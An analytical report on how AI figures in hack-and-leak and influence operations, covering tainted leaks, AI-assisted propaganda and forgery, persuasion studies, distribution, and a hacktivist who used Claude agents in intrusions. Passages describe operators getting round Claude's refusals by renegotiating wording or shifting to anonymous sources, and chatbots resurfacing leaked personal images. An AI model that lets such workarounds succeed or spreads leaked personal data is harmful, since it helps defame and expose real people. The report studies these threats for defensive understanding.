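On 7 October 2016 the journalist David Satter, a Kremlin critic whom Russia had banned three years earlier, typed his password into a fake Google page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, published some of his documents. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab got the originals from Satter and compared them with the published versions. Their report, *Tainted Leaks* (2017), gave its name to the technique of altering stolen documents before leaking them.

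Several of the documents showed no sign of tampering. The exception was Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a US government broadcaster. The original listed 14 articles from the project, on subjects including history and economics, and CyberBerkut's version added ten entries. Almost all of these were genuine articles, but other outlets had published them, and most concerned corruption among people close to Vladimir Putin. Work by Alexei Navalny, the anti-corruption campaigner and opposition politician, appeared repeatedly.

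The forger also deleted references to Radio Liberty and adjusted dates and numbers to fit the longer list. These changes made one broadcaster's project look like a secret foreign programme that paid Russians to attack Putin. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, quoted people who called it evidence that the CIA was trying to start a "colour revolution".

Satter had written the report, and nearly all the added articles existed, but the connection between them was false. Inventing that connection took knowledge of Russian politics more than writing skill. One new entry described an article that the newspaper Vedomosti was supposedly going to publish two or three days after the leak. Citizen Lab thought the forger might have learned of the article through surveillance, but could not find it, so the entry may have been a bad guess or an invention.

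CyberBerkut had released altered documents before. In November 2015 it published files from the Open Society Foundations, a US-based grant-maker, after adding a row to a budget to make the organisation appear to fund Navalny's foundation. The forger put a sum of money in the column for approval dates and, in another document, left the word "an" in front of "news sites". The case became public because DCLeaks, the GRU's website, later published the same documents without the changes and the magazine Foreign Policy compared the two versions, not because of these mistakes.

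### Why real documents make a false one believable

Readers judge a document partly by what surrounds it. If a reporter checks five emails from a release and all five are real, the sixth will look real too. Citizen Lab argues that this can help a forgery pass a first inspection. Leaks also appeal to readers because people expect private messages to be more honest than public statements.

Denying an altered document is hard because the victim may have to publish the true version to prove the alteration, and that version could itself be sensitive. Denying one document also more or less confirms that the rest of the release is authentic. Denial is even harder for someone like Navalny, whose name the forger added to another person's document. He knew that the claim about him was false, but he had no original to compare it with.

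Mixing in forgeries is also risky for the operator. In 2017 Emmanuel Macron's campaign quickly said the files stolen from it included fakes, and Citizen Lab thinks this may have made journalists less eager to report on them. Campaign staff later claimed to have planted some of the fakes, which cast doubt on everything else. An operator with a damaging authentic document therefore has good reason not to alter it. Easier forgery could even help some targets dismiss an authentic leak as fake.

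Citizen Lab found that Satter's attackers had 218 targets connected to at least 39 countries. It argued that analysing material from so many targets would take a professional, well-resourced operator, and that carefully altering some of it in a short time would take even more. AI could plausibly reduce that labour. In the Satter case, however, the forger altered only one document and had about two weeks to do it.

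### Operators who have used AI to frame or forge

Anthropic describes several operators who used Claude to give material a misleading story or source. It does not report that any of them started from stolen private documents, so their cases are evidence only about individual tasks.

GTG-24015 is a set of four accounts whose users supplied content to Russian state media, including RT, RIA Novosti and several branches of Sputnik. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova. Another turned newswire copy and material from Russia's foreign intelligence service into captions and scripts for live television. In one case, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

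A human sub-editor could have deleted those warnings just as easily. Any uplift came from the amount of work one person could do. Anthropic says this was well beyond what a single employee could have produced unaided, but it gives no figures for either amount. The published results it could match ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

The French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites came closer to what a leaker does with authentic material. It had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and add a political angle to stories that had none. A leaker could use a model to slant an ambiguous email in the same way.

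Other operators invented the evidence. GTG-84005, the election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, produced fake intelligence dossiers with allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude looked for evidence to support claims about named people and found none. In the Central African Republic, GTG-04001 forged communications from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. The forger built them from original design files, and the authentic layout was probably much of what made them credible. Anthropic does not say how much of the forging Claude did.

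Claude refused some requests in both operations, with different results. In the Malaysian case, it identified one dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. In the Central African case, the operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but if the new version left out the names, the refusal may have protected those people from arrest or worse.

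The nearest public example of an AI-made fake leak is "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT to create documents that looked leaked. Nobody has reported authentic stolen documents alongside them, so this was forgery. No public case shows an operator using a language model to alter a stolen document and then publishing it. Such a case would be easy to miss, because comparing a document with its original shows what changed but not whether a person or a model changed it.

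### Real footage with false voices

Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned influence operation, has made some videos that resemble tainted leaks. *Stolen voices* (2025), by the disinformation research group ISD, examined 135 items the operation posted on X between January and March 2025. About 40% of the videos combined what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated audio, so that they seemed to say something false or inflammatory.

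The operation copied academics' voices roughly four times as often as those of people in other sectors. Viewers tend to trust a professor's expertise but rarely know what a particular professor sounds like. It also targeted journalists. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counted nearly 600 false items since September 2024, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. A separate Russian operation, Storm-1516, also impersonates real journalists, according to Maldita.es (2026).

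Only one of the 135 items spread widely. It claimed that the US aid agency had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, and it got more than 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it. ISD does not credit voice cloning for the item's reach. It considers many of the operation's claims, such as invented assassination plots, too extreme to catch on. It is more worried about subtler fakes, such as a made-up quotation in which a European politician criticises Donald Trump.

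A fake voice laid over public footage is easier to disprove than an altered email. The speaker can deny it, and anyone who finds the original clip can compare the two. The original of a stolen email is usually in a private mailbox, where the public can't check it.

### What the writing costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated when a propagandist would save money by having a model write short social media posts. A person checks each draft before it goes out. Using the model is cheaper when

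(w / (αL) + IC) × (1 / p) < w / L

The right side, w/L, is the cost of one human-written post, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. The left side is the cost of generating and checking enough drafts to get one usable post, where α is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post, IC is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable.

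According to press reports, Russian propaganda workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an expected value of $0.44. A model's draft costs about a cent, so nearly all the expense is labour. Using a model then saves money roughly when α > 1/p, where α is the number of drafts a person can check in the time it takes to write one post, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. For example, someone who can check four drafts in that time will about break even if one draft in four is usable.

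Musser had little evidence on checking speed and allowed α to be anywhere from 2 to 10. Overall, Musser found that a model would start to save money once roughly 25% of its drafts were usable, with savings of up to 70% for a highly reliable model. Models have improved much since 2023, so many propagandists are probably well past that threshold. Musser also found that even states running many large campaigns were unlikely to save money by training their own models.

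These amounts are small for a hack-and-leak operation. At $0.44 each, 1,000 posts cost $440, and a model would save at most about $310 of that. By comparison, the GRU allegedly laundered more than $95,000 to pay for servers and other expenses in 2016. Musser acknowledges that writing may cost some operations less than running fake accounts or finding the right channels. The estimate also covers only short posts, and nobody has published comparable figures for convincingly altering a document such as a ministry's budget.

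### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from RT and a right-wing American site, The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles instead. They accidentally published some of the model's notes along with the text, which revealed the change.

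Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared 22,889 articles from before and after that date, spanning April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. They chose the busier period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and using those months would have exaggerated the change. The articles also covered a wider range of subjects after the switch, with an index of topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45.

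A survey experiment with 880 American adults tested the quality of ten articles about Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

This is the best before-and-after evidence on AI and propaganda from a real operation, but it compares AI with copying, not with human writers. The operators already had a nearly free supply of articles, and AI gave them control over the slant. The leaked notes show that they could have the model rewrite a Fox News story to be more cynical about NATO or more favourable to Trump. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that the operators changed something else when they adopted AI.

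The rewritten news, which AI made easier to produce, was probably a backdrop for invented stories. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen of these. One claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as carefully crafted and do not show that AI wrote them. The everyday articles made the site look like a real news outlet, much as Satter's unaltered documents made the altered one look real.

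### Persuasion experiments

In *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles by GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and sometimes as persuasive as the propagandists' articles when a person edited the model's instructions or picked its best output.

Later experiments have been much larger and have mostly tested conversation. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, talked with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

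Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about seven points. That figure is more relevant to leaks, since most people learn of a leak from a headline or a post.

The models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In one test, telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

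Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the persuasiveness of models and skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. It seems to have done so by writing more, at 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An influence operator might likewise gain less from AI when writing short posts.

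Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a leak in the last days of an election campaign, which needs to work for only a few days, than for a long effort to discredit someone.

Opinions of well-known candidates may also be harder to shift than opinions of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her. That is less than half the average in the British policy experiments, although the experiments used different questions in different countries.

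### From persuasion to belief in a leak

None of these experiments showed participants a stolen document, which persuades in a different way. An argument for higher taxes can persuade a reader who doesn't trust its author, but a leaked email mostly works if the reader believes that the target wrote it and that it means what the operator says it means. Skill at writing persuasive arguments therefore doesn't guarantee success at persuading people with leaked documents.

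The setting also differed, since participants were volunteers in online surveys. The median conversation in the 2026 trials lasted 14 minutes, and both teams doubt that many people would sustain such conversations outside a survey.

The public may also never see the operator's own wording. In 2016, for example, most people learned of the Democratic emails from reporters. When a newspaper writes the story, a model's ability to write a more persuasive one hardly matters. The operator's framing matters more when a group publishes its own leaks, as Handala usually does.

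In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied. This finding probably does carry over to tainted leaks, because people who can't spot a false claim in a conversation are unlikely to spot one in a budget table. But the public usually gets a denial from the target and news coverage to help them, which the participants didn't have.

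A direct test would show different groups the same leak with either human or AI framing, then measure what each group believed about the target. Until someone runs it, the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that text from a model can change political opinions about as well as text from a person, and sometimes better.

### Was writing ever scarce?

Sceptics argue that propagandists didn't need the help AI offers. Some participants at a 2020 workshop quoted by Musser thought human labour might remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation, but others disagreed. Past leaks mostly support the sceptics. The GRU officers behind Guccifer 2.0 got by looking up a few English phrases, DC Weekly filled its pages by copying, and the forger in the Satter case added ten entries to a list.

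The opposing argument starts from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 election. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency had a team of 400 people who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak. That is about 2.5 items per person per week, far below the 5 to 25 posts an hour in Musser's sources. Either the staff spent most of their time on other work or the two counts cover different things. Still, few groups could hire 400 people for any purpose.

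*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points to the "illusory truth effect", the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have encountered several times. A group that can restate one accusation in hundreds of ways might therefore gain from repetition even if no single version is especially persuasive.

The ability to write in many languages is probably the better argument that models would help. Three Iranian state-aligned operations that Anthropic groups as GTG-34001 used Claude to turn official bulletins into content in six languages, and they planned to cover 20. Hiring writers for that many languages would be expensive for a small group. But an operation can produce fluent text without knowing its audience, as the Macron leak showed.

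The two sides are largely describing different operations. Someone who gives one archive to one newspaper needs only a covering note, so AI saves almost no work. A group that publishes a new batch every week, in several languages and under its own name, has to write constantly, and AI could determine whether a few people can keep that up. In either case, a model can't supply a damaging fact that the documents don't contain, and an operator who invents one risks being exposed if someone produces the original document.

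## Distribution: getting the material seen

Anyone can put a document online for almost nothing, but getting people to look at it is much harder. The British trade documents leaked in 2019 were on Reddit for about five weeks before a party leader made them national news. Operators can try several ways to get material seen.

The simplest way for hackers to distribute leaked material is to post it on their own website or channel. Handala has both. According to Anthropic, the lone hacktivist GTG-50029 put an encrypted archive for each victim on a leak site on Tor, a network that hides the location of websites and their visitors. The operator of such a site controls what appears and when, but few people find it by chance. Accounts on large social media platforms are easier to find, until the platform removes them. RRM Canada thinks Handala has so little presence there because it frequently breaks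 the platforms' rules.

Operators who want a larger audience can try to build one with fake accounts and fake news sites, or reach the existing audiences of real journalists, politicians or state broadcasters. More recently, chatbots have become another route, because someone who asks a chatbot about a leak may get an answer that points to the documents, even if no newspaper has published them.

Most public evidence about AI's role in distribution comes from influence operations that spread articles, comments and videos. The threat reports don't describe these operations spreading stolen documents, so any conclusions about hack-and-leak operations are inferences.

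### Seventy news sites with few readers

A small operation can now produce a lot of text. Anthropic traced GTG-54002, a network of about 70 fake news sites, to a French advertising agency called LKM Company. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists.

The agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and gave each site a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake accounts, many with AI-generated profile pictures, commented on the posts. The network had no consistent politics, and Anthropic thinks it changed sides according to who was paying. Its 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported the Congolese government in its dispute with Rwanda.

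The Congo page was the most popular and most shared account in the network during the first few weeks. But fake personas, most of them tied to Congo, were following the network's accounts at the time, so the page's popularity doesn't show that real Congolese readers had found it.

Anthropic rated the network Category Two on the Breakout Scale and says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, which may partly explain the low engagement. However, the sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025, when several posted nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers only activity it disrupted from December onwards, so the network had at least eleven weeks to find readers. A genuine local newspaper might also need longer than that to build an audience, but it would probably have attracted a few readers by then.

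The Malaysian platform GTG-84005 also reached Category Two. It ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The platform's dashboard let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. An outsider who sees a large view count may therefore learn only how many views the operator ordered.

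### Two years of low ratings

OpenAI had been reporting similar results since 2024. In August of that year, it banned accounts that an Iranian influence operation was using to write about both sides of the US presidential election with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* put the operation at the low end of Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which rates impact from one to six. Most of the operation's posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no indication that people were sharing its articles on social media.

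The same operation, STORM-2035, did even worse in 2025, when it posted on X through accounts posing as Latinos. OpenAI (2025) found that its typical tweets got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, and rated the operation Category One.

Video didn't solve the distribution problem either. The operation OpenAI calls Stop News used an AI newsreader on YouTube and TikTok, with about 1,900 followers on each. OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, an average of 5,100, but saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared them or the media had cited them. The operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. OpenAI had given Stop News a Category Three rating in 2024, largely because of apparent "information partnerships", so its connections to others seem to have mattered more than its own channels.

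OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) again reported no meaningful breakout, this time for the campaign against American data centres. The International Burke Institute, the sham expert community run from Russia, did slightly better in August. Its social media posts typically got few views, but the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One of these channels posed as an American news outlet but described itself in garbled English ("a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy").

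In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that influence operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI for research, writing and translation, and that some were making material for printed posters. Some had asked Google's models for help with articles and code. Google had not found the resulting content in circulation, and said none of these attempts had given influence campaigns a breakthrough capability.

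Google's failure to find the content is weaker evidence than its judgement about capability. An article that someone has edited and published under a false name is hard to trace to a chatbot, so some of the material may have circulated unnoticed.

### The fake journalists and the fake research centre

In October 2026, OpenAI rated two operations 4 and 5 out of 6, when few campaigns had risen above 1 or 2, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*. OpenAI calls the operations "Bogus Bylines" and "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

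The Iranian operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The count includes republished pieces, so editors may have accepted fewer. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial contractor's work but did not name one.

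One of the seven was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer. Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, reports that a small Florida newspaper published a column by Hoskins warning Americans about the consequences of the war. Similar articles appeared on Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Daily Kos lets readers publish their own posts, so an article can appear there without an editor choosing it.

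The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, improve long articles and prepare pitches to editors, and they got articles into established publications. They also used it to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but Antoniuk reports that these attracted few likes, views or replies.

It is not clear how many people read the articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but that is a poor guide to how many people read any particular column. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

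Dark Clark is named after Mia Clark, the invented leader of the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and were also interested in the domestic politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

The fakes connected with the operation drew the clearest public reactions. In March, Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, they released a clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government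 denied the claim.

The water clip is probably the closest of these cases to a leak, because it offered an insider's account of something the government was hiding. That might have helped it spread. But people in La Paz already had reason to expect an emergency because of the protests, and nobody has tested whether the same claim would have spread as a plain rumour. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for audio recordings, but a person could also write such scripts in a few minutes.

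Denials are an imperfect measure of a claim's reach. They show that the claim worried officials, but some people may have first heard it from the denial.

| Operation | Main route | Response that investigators could see | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, 2025 | Fake accounts on X | 150 to 350 views for a typical tweet, no likes | One |
| STORM-2035, 2024 | Social media accounts and websites | Few or no likes, shares or comments on most posts | Low end of Two |
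| GTG-54002 | About 70 fake news sites and over 300 fake accounts | Little engagement from real readers | Two |
| GTG-84005 | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Only the operator's own figures | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Sham expert community, social media, Telegram | Few views on posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most Telegram channels | Low end of Three |
| Bogus Bylines | Articles in real publications | Almost 100 articles, often with few comments | Four |
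| Dark Clark | Sham research centre with local staff, fake recordings | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |

### Borrowed audiences

Both of the highly rated operations relied on audiences that other people had built. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked into the campaigns the operators described in their internal reports. Campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that used fake social media accounts.

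The ratings are poor evidence for this, because the Breakout Scale rates an operation higher for appearing in mainstream outlets, whether or not anyone reads the articles. Comparing the articles with the comments in Bogus Bylines is more useful, because the same operators produced both with the same tool. Even that comparison is imperfect, since the articles were longer and the operators probably put more care into them.

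Inventing a respectable institution is not enough to get material seen. The Burke Institute was also invented, and it listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR says none of them had heard of it. The institute's website was largely copied work, whereas Dark Clark's research centre had paid staff in Latin America who produced original research. Dark Clark also tied its fakes to local disputes. Either difference, or luck, could explain why Dark Clark went further, but there are too few cases to tell.

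Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that both operations closely resembled complex influence operations "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. This fits Google's finding from May. An operation that uses AI can reach a large audience even if the AI contributed little to its reach.

State media are the most dependable way to reach an audience, at least for operators whose government owns some. Anthropic reported that most of the influence content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest authentic reach came through state broadcasters, including a radio station in the Central African Republic. In Moldova, a former Sputnik editor used Claude to prepare stories that then appeared across a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets. Readers could mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. These outlets had audiences before anyone on their staff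 used Claude. Handala also benefits from Iranian state-affiliated media, which already repeat many of its claims.

A popular social media account can also get material seen, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI suspected this was why some AI-generated posts did much better than others from the same batch.

### Six chatbots and Handala's leak

The leak of Iran International journalists' documents in July 2025 did involve authentic stolen material, and RRM Canada examined what chatbots did with it.

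At first the documents spread in the usual way. Handala announced the hack on 8 July and released the material through its website and an associated Telegram channel. By 11 July the material had reached X and Facebook. Posts got up to 2,200 interactions and 225,000 views, depending on the platform, which RRM Canada considered low to medium engagement. The social media campaign seemed to have stopped by early August.

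RRM Canada tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek would retrieve and share the leaked information. All six described the operation in detail, named the people affected and explained what kind of material had leaked. They also gave links, and in some cases images. In RRM Canada's sample outputs, ChatGPT and Gemini reproduced leaked images, Grok displayed X posts that contained them, and Claude and DeepSeek cited Handala's website. The chatbots also cited unreliable or state-linked sources, or repeated Handala's unverified accusations against the broadcaster.

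RRM Canada says the prompts it needed varied, but it published none of them. Withholding them is sensible when the answers expose people's passports, but it means readers can't tell whether the chatbots named the journalists in reply to a simple question about the news or only after some persistence. RRM Canada also doesn't say how many attempts it made or how often the chatbots refused. The test therefore shows that each chatbot could give out this information, but not how readily it did so.

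The test didn't include a comparison with an ordinary search engine either. RRM Canada blames search engines as well as chatbots for making the material easy to find, and someone using a search engine might have reached the same pages in about the same time. Nobody has counted how many people asked a chatbot about the leak. The test covered only one leak, and the companies have since released newer models, which could behave better or worse.

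RRM Canada's published results show only that chatbots found leaked material that was already online. There is no sign that Handala did anything to attract them, though RRM Canada's title makes it sound like a deliberate technique by describing Handala as amplifying the leak through chatbots.

The chatbots could still prolong the harm. Most social media posts disappear from people's feeds within days, and the campaign to promote these lasted about a month. A chatbot can find an old page whenever someone asks the right question, and RRM Canada noted that some chatbots continued to produce the leaked images on request.

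### Local news sites written for chatbots

Some people deliberately write for chatbots. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites about American elections that the Israeli threat intelligence firm VisionHeight discovered. The firm first reported 37 sites in six states. Its co-founder Nitsan Daniel then told Johnson that the network covered at least 14 states and 460 pages. Each state usually had five or six sites, with names such as "Peach State Bulletin", and the sites cited one another.

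A human reader would find the pages very dull. They repeat hundreds of times, with small changes, that a particular candidate is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing, taxes or some other issue. A chatbot asked to compare two candidates will often search the web and may find one of these pages. The sites also explicitly allow the big American AI companies to collect their content, while many news publishers block those companies.

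Johnson writes that this can "essentially train" an AI to give the desired answer, but the process in the article is closer to an ordinary web search. The chatbot looks up a page when someone asks a question, and its underlying model doesn't have to learn anything from the page. If the page were removed or the chatbot stopped relying on it, the effect would presumably disappear.

There is little evidence so far that the sites worked. VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had cited one page as its first source for an answer, but most of the firm's research concerned AI answers in Google search. Nobody has shown that a voter received an answer citing the sites and believed it. VisionHeight, which sells intelligence about such threats, did not attribute the network to any actor. Daniel thought both foreign and domestic groups could easily reproduce it.

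Châtelet (2025), in *Exposing Pravda*, had already investigated how Russia was using Wikipedia and AI chatbots to extend its influence campaigns. Neither that investigation nor VisionHeight's concerned the promotion of stolen documents. A page praising a candidate for county office also has much less competition than a page about a famous politician's emails. If the press covers a leak, there will be many news articles for a chatbot to find, including some that explain who probably stole the material.

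### Is attention still the limit?

OpenAI's Ben Nimmo argued that AI helped operators write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He said they would struggle unless they could put the content in front of people "in a way that seems credible" (Michigan Public, 2024).

The later cases mostly support this. GTG-54002 published about 90 times as many articles as Bogus Bylines placed, but apparently reached fewer real people. An operator can produce more articles at almost no cost, but readers have no more time to read them.

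The number of attempts may matter less than who picks them up, although a supporter of mass production could argue that most propaganda has always failed and that more attempts give an operator more chances at the one success it needs. Operation Overload had one widely seen item out of the 135 that ISD examined, and a conspiracy account had shared it. At that rate, GTG-54002's 8,913 articles would have produced 66 successes, but Anthropic found no breakout. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two operations differ in too many ways for the rate to be a fair prediction.

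AI may help more with persuading editors than with reaching readers directly. An Iranian operator with weak English would once have needed an editor or translator to pass as an American freelancer, because clumsy writing might have made a newspaper suspicious. ChatGPT can fix that writing. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI said AI gives malicious actors greater fluency and editorial ability, along with scale and efficiency. Still, Bogus Bylines placed only six or seven articles a month. One bilingual editor could have handled that, so AI may have saved the operation only a modest salary.

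Methods that work for placing opinion columns may also not work for leaks. An editor mostly has to decide whether an unknown freelancer's column is worth printing, while a reporter who receives stolen documents has to work out whether they are authentic, who took them and why. In 2024 the large newsrooms turned down files stolen from the Trump campaign because of where they came from and how little news they contained, and better English would not have changed either.

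Unlike GTG-54002, however, someone with a real leak has information that nobody else can offer. A newspaper can ignore another article about Congolese minerals, but its reporters will probably at least open a file from inside a presidential campaign. The poor results of AI-assisted networks may therefore understate how far a good leak would spread. That reach would come from the documents rather than the AI, as it did in 2016, when leaks spread without help from chatbots.

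The argument about attention applies least to leaks aimed at a private person. Newspapers have little reason to print a journalist's driving licence, but the leaker may not need press coverage if a chatbot will find the licence for anyone who asks. In that case, only the person searching for it has to use AI.

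## Cases in which one operator used AI at several stages

Most of the evidence for the different stages comes from different operators. In 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist came closest to using AI throughout a single operation. A Chinese police influence programme and Iran's state hackers also used AI for several kinds of work, though neither case is known to include both a theft and a leak.

### The French-speaking hacktivist

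In spring 2026 the hacktivist GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with software companies that served them. Anthropic did not name the victims or state their politics. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identified them as French far-right organisations. Loupia's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (2026) added that the hacker had broken into an unidentified political party.

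The hacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Anthropic estimates that the hacker took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data. The Macron leak was about as large but contained a lot of correspondence, while this data consisted mainly of databases. These held records of party donors and members, data from a payment provider, and student applications, some from minors. The hacker also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

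The hacker then set up a leak site with an encrypted archive for each victim, and a service where people could search by name for individuals linked to the political movement.

#### Intrusion

AI use is best documented at this stage. The hacker built a system to manage several AI agents that explored targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. Claude helped develop and debug the attack on the undocumented flaw that got the hacker into at least four websites. Agents also collected about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

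At one media outlet, the hacker planted code that recorded technical details of thousands of readers' browsers and used it to look for the editorial staff's logins. Those logins could have given access to correspondence with sources, but Anthropic does not say whether the hacker obtained any.

Anthropic counts this campaign among the most autonomous in its report. The hacker still had to choose the targets and set up the system, partly from publicly available attack software. Anthropic doesn't say what the hacker could do before using Claude, so it is hard to judge how much Claude added to their abilities.

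#### Triage

For the lookup service, the hacker combined the newly stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches, including national health identifiers and information from the justice system. The software put phone numbers and identity numbers into a standard format, cross-referenced the records and ranked the search results.

Anthropic describes this as AI-assisted software engineering. Once the program exists, it can match millions of records without a model reading them, but it would be little help in finding an embarrassing email. Anthropic does not report that Claude or any other model read the 15,000 messages.

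Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, reported that the hacker used at least one Chinese AI in addition to Claude to collect and sort personal data on thousands of people connected with a French political party or with Frontières, a far-right magazine.

#### Framing

Anthropic does not describe any AI-written article, headline or statement accompanying the data, or any invented source for it. However, the lookup service itself conveyed a simple message that the people listed in it belonged to a particular political movement.

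That message could be wrong about some of them. A researcher might subscribe to a far-right magazine to study it, and a search by name can return someone else with the same name. Anthropic gives no error rate for the service. An error could be serious for the person, who would have no obvious way to correct it.

#### Distribution

The hacker published the lookup service on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through networks such as Tor. Claude presumably contributed to distribution by helping to write the software, but Anthropic attributes the publishing to the hacker. Anthropic mentions no fake accounts, AI-written posts or approaches to reporters.

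The public may have been able to read very little on the leak site. Its archives were encrypted, and Anthropic does not say whether the hacker ever released a key.

#### How the leak was received

Anthropic gives no figures for visits to the leak site or searches on the lookup service. It does not rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, which it uses only for its influence cases.

The headlines in the French coverage in September, which followed Anthropic's report, were about the hacker, the AI and the people whose data was exposed, and none mentioned a revelation from the stolen mailbox. Rahmoune (2026), in *Fuites chez Frontières*, warned that the data of tens of thousands of the magazine's subscribers was in danger. That is a serious privacy story, but it doesn't turn readers against the magazine as a leaked scandal might.

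A second leak in the autumn could easily be confused with this one. In November, *Le Rassemblement national avoue avoir subi une cyberattaque* (Boero, 2026) reported that France's Rassemblement National had confirmed an attack on its membership management tool. A few days earlier, a hacker had released 150,000 records presented as those of the party's members. No public evidence links that attack to GTG-50029 or to AI.

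GTG-50029 may have been more than one person. Anthropic says a single person created the whole lookup platform, while Paquette leaves open whether the attacks came from one hacker or a team. If three or four people shared the work, the uplift would be smaller, though 42 targets would still be a lot for a group of that size.

### China's "cyber special operations"

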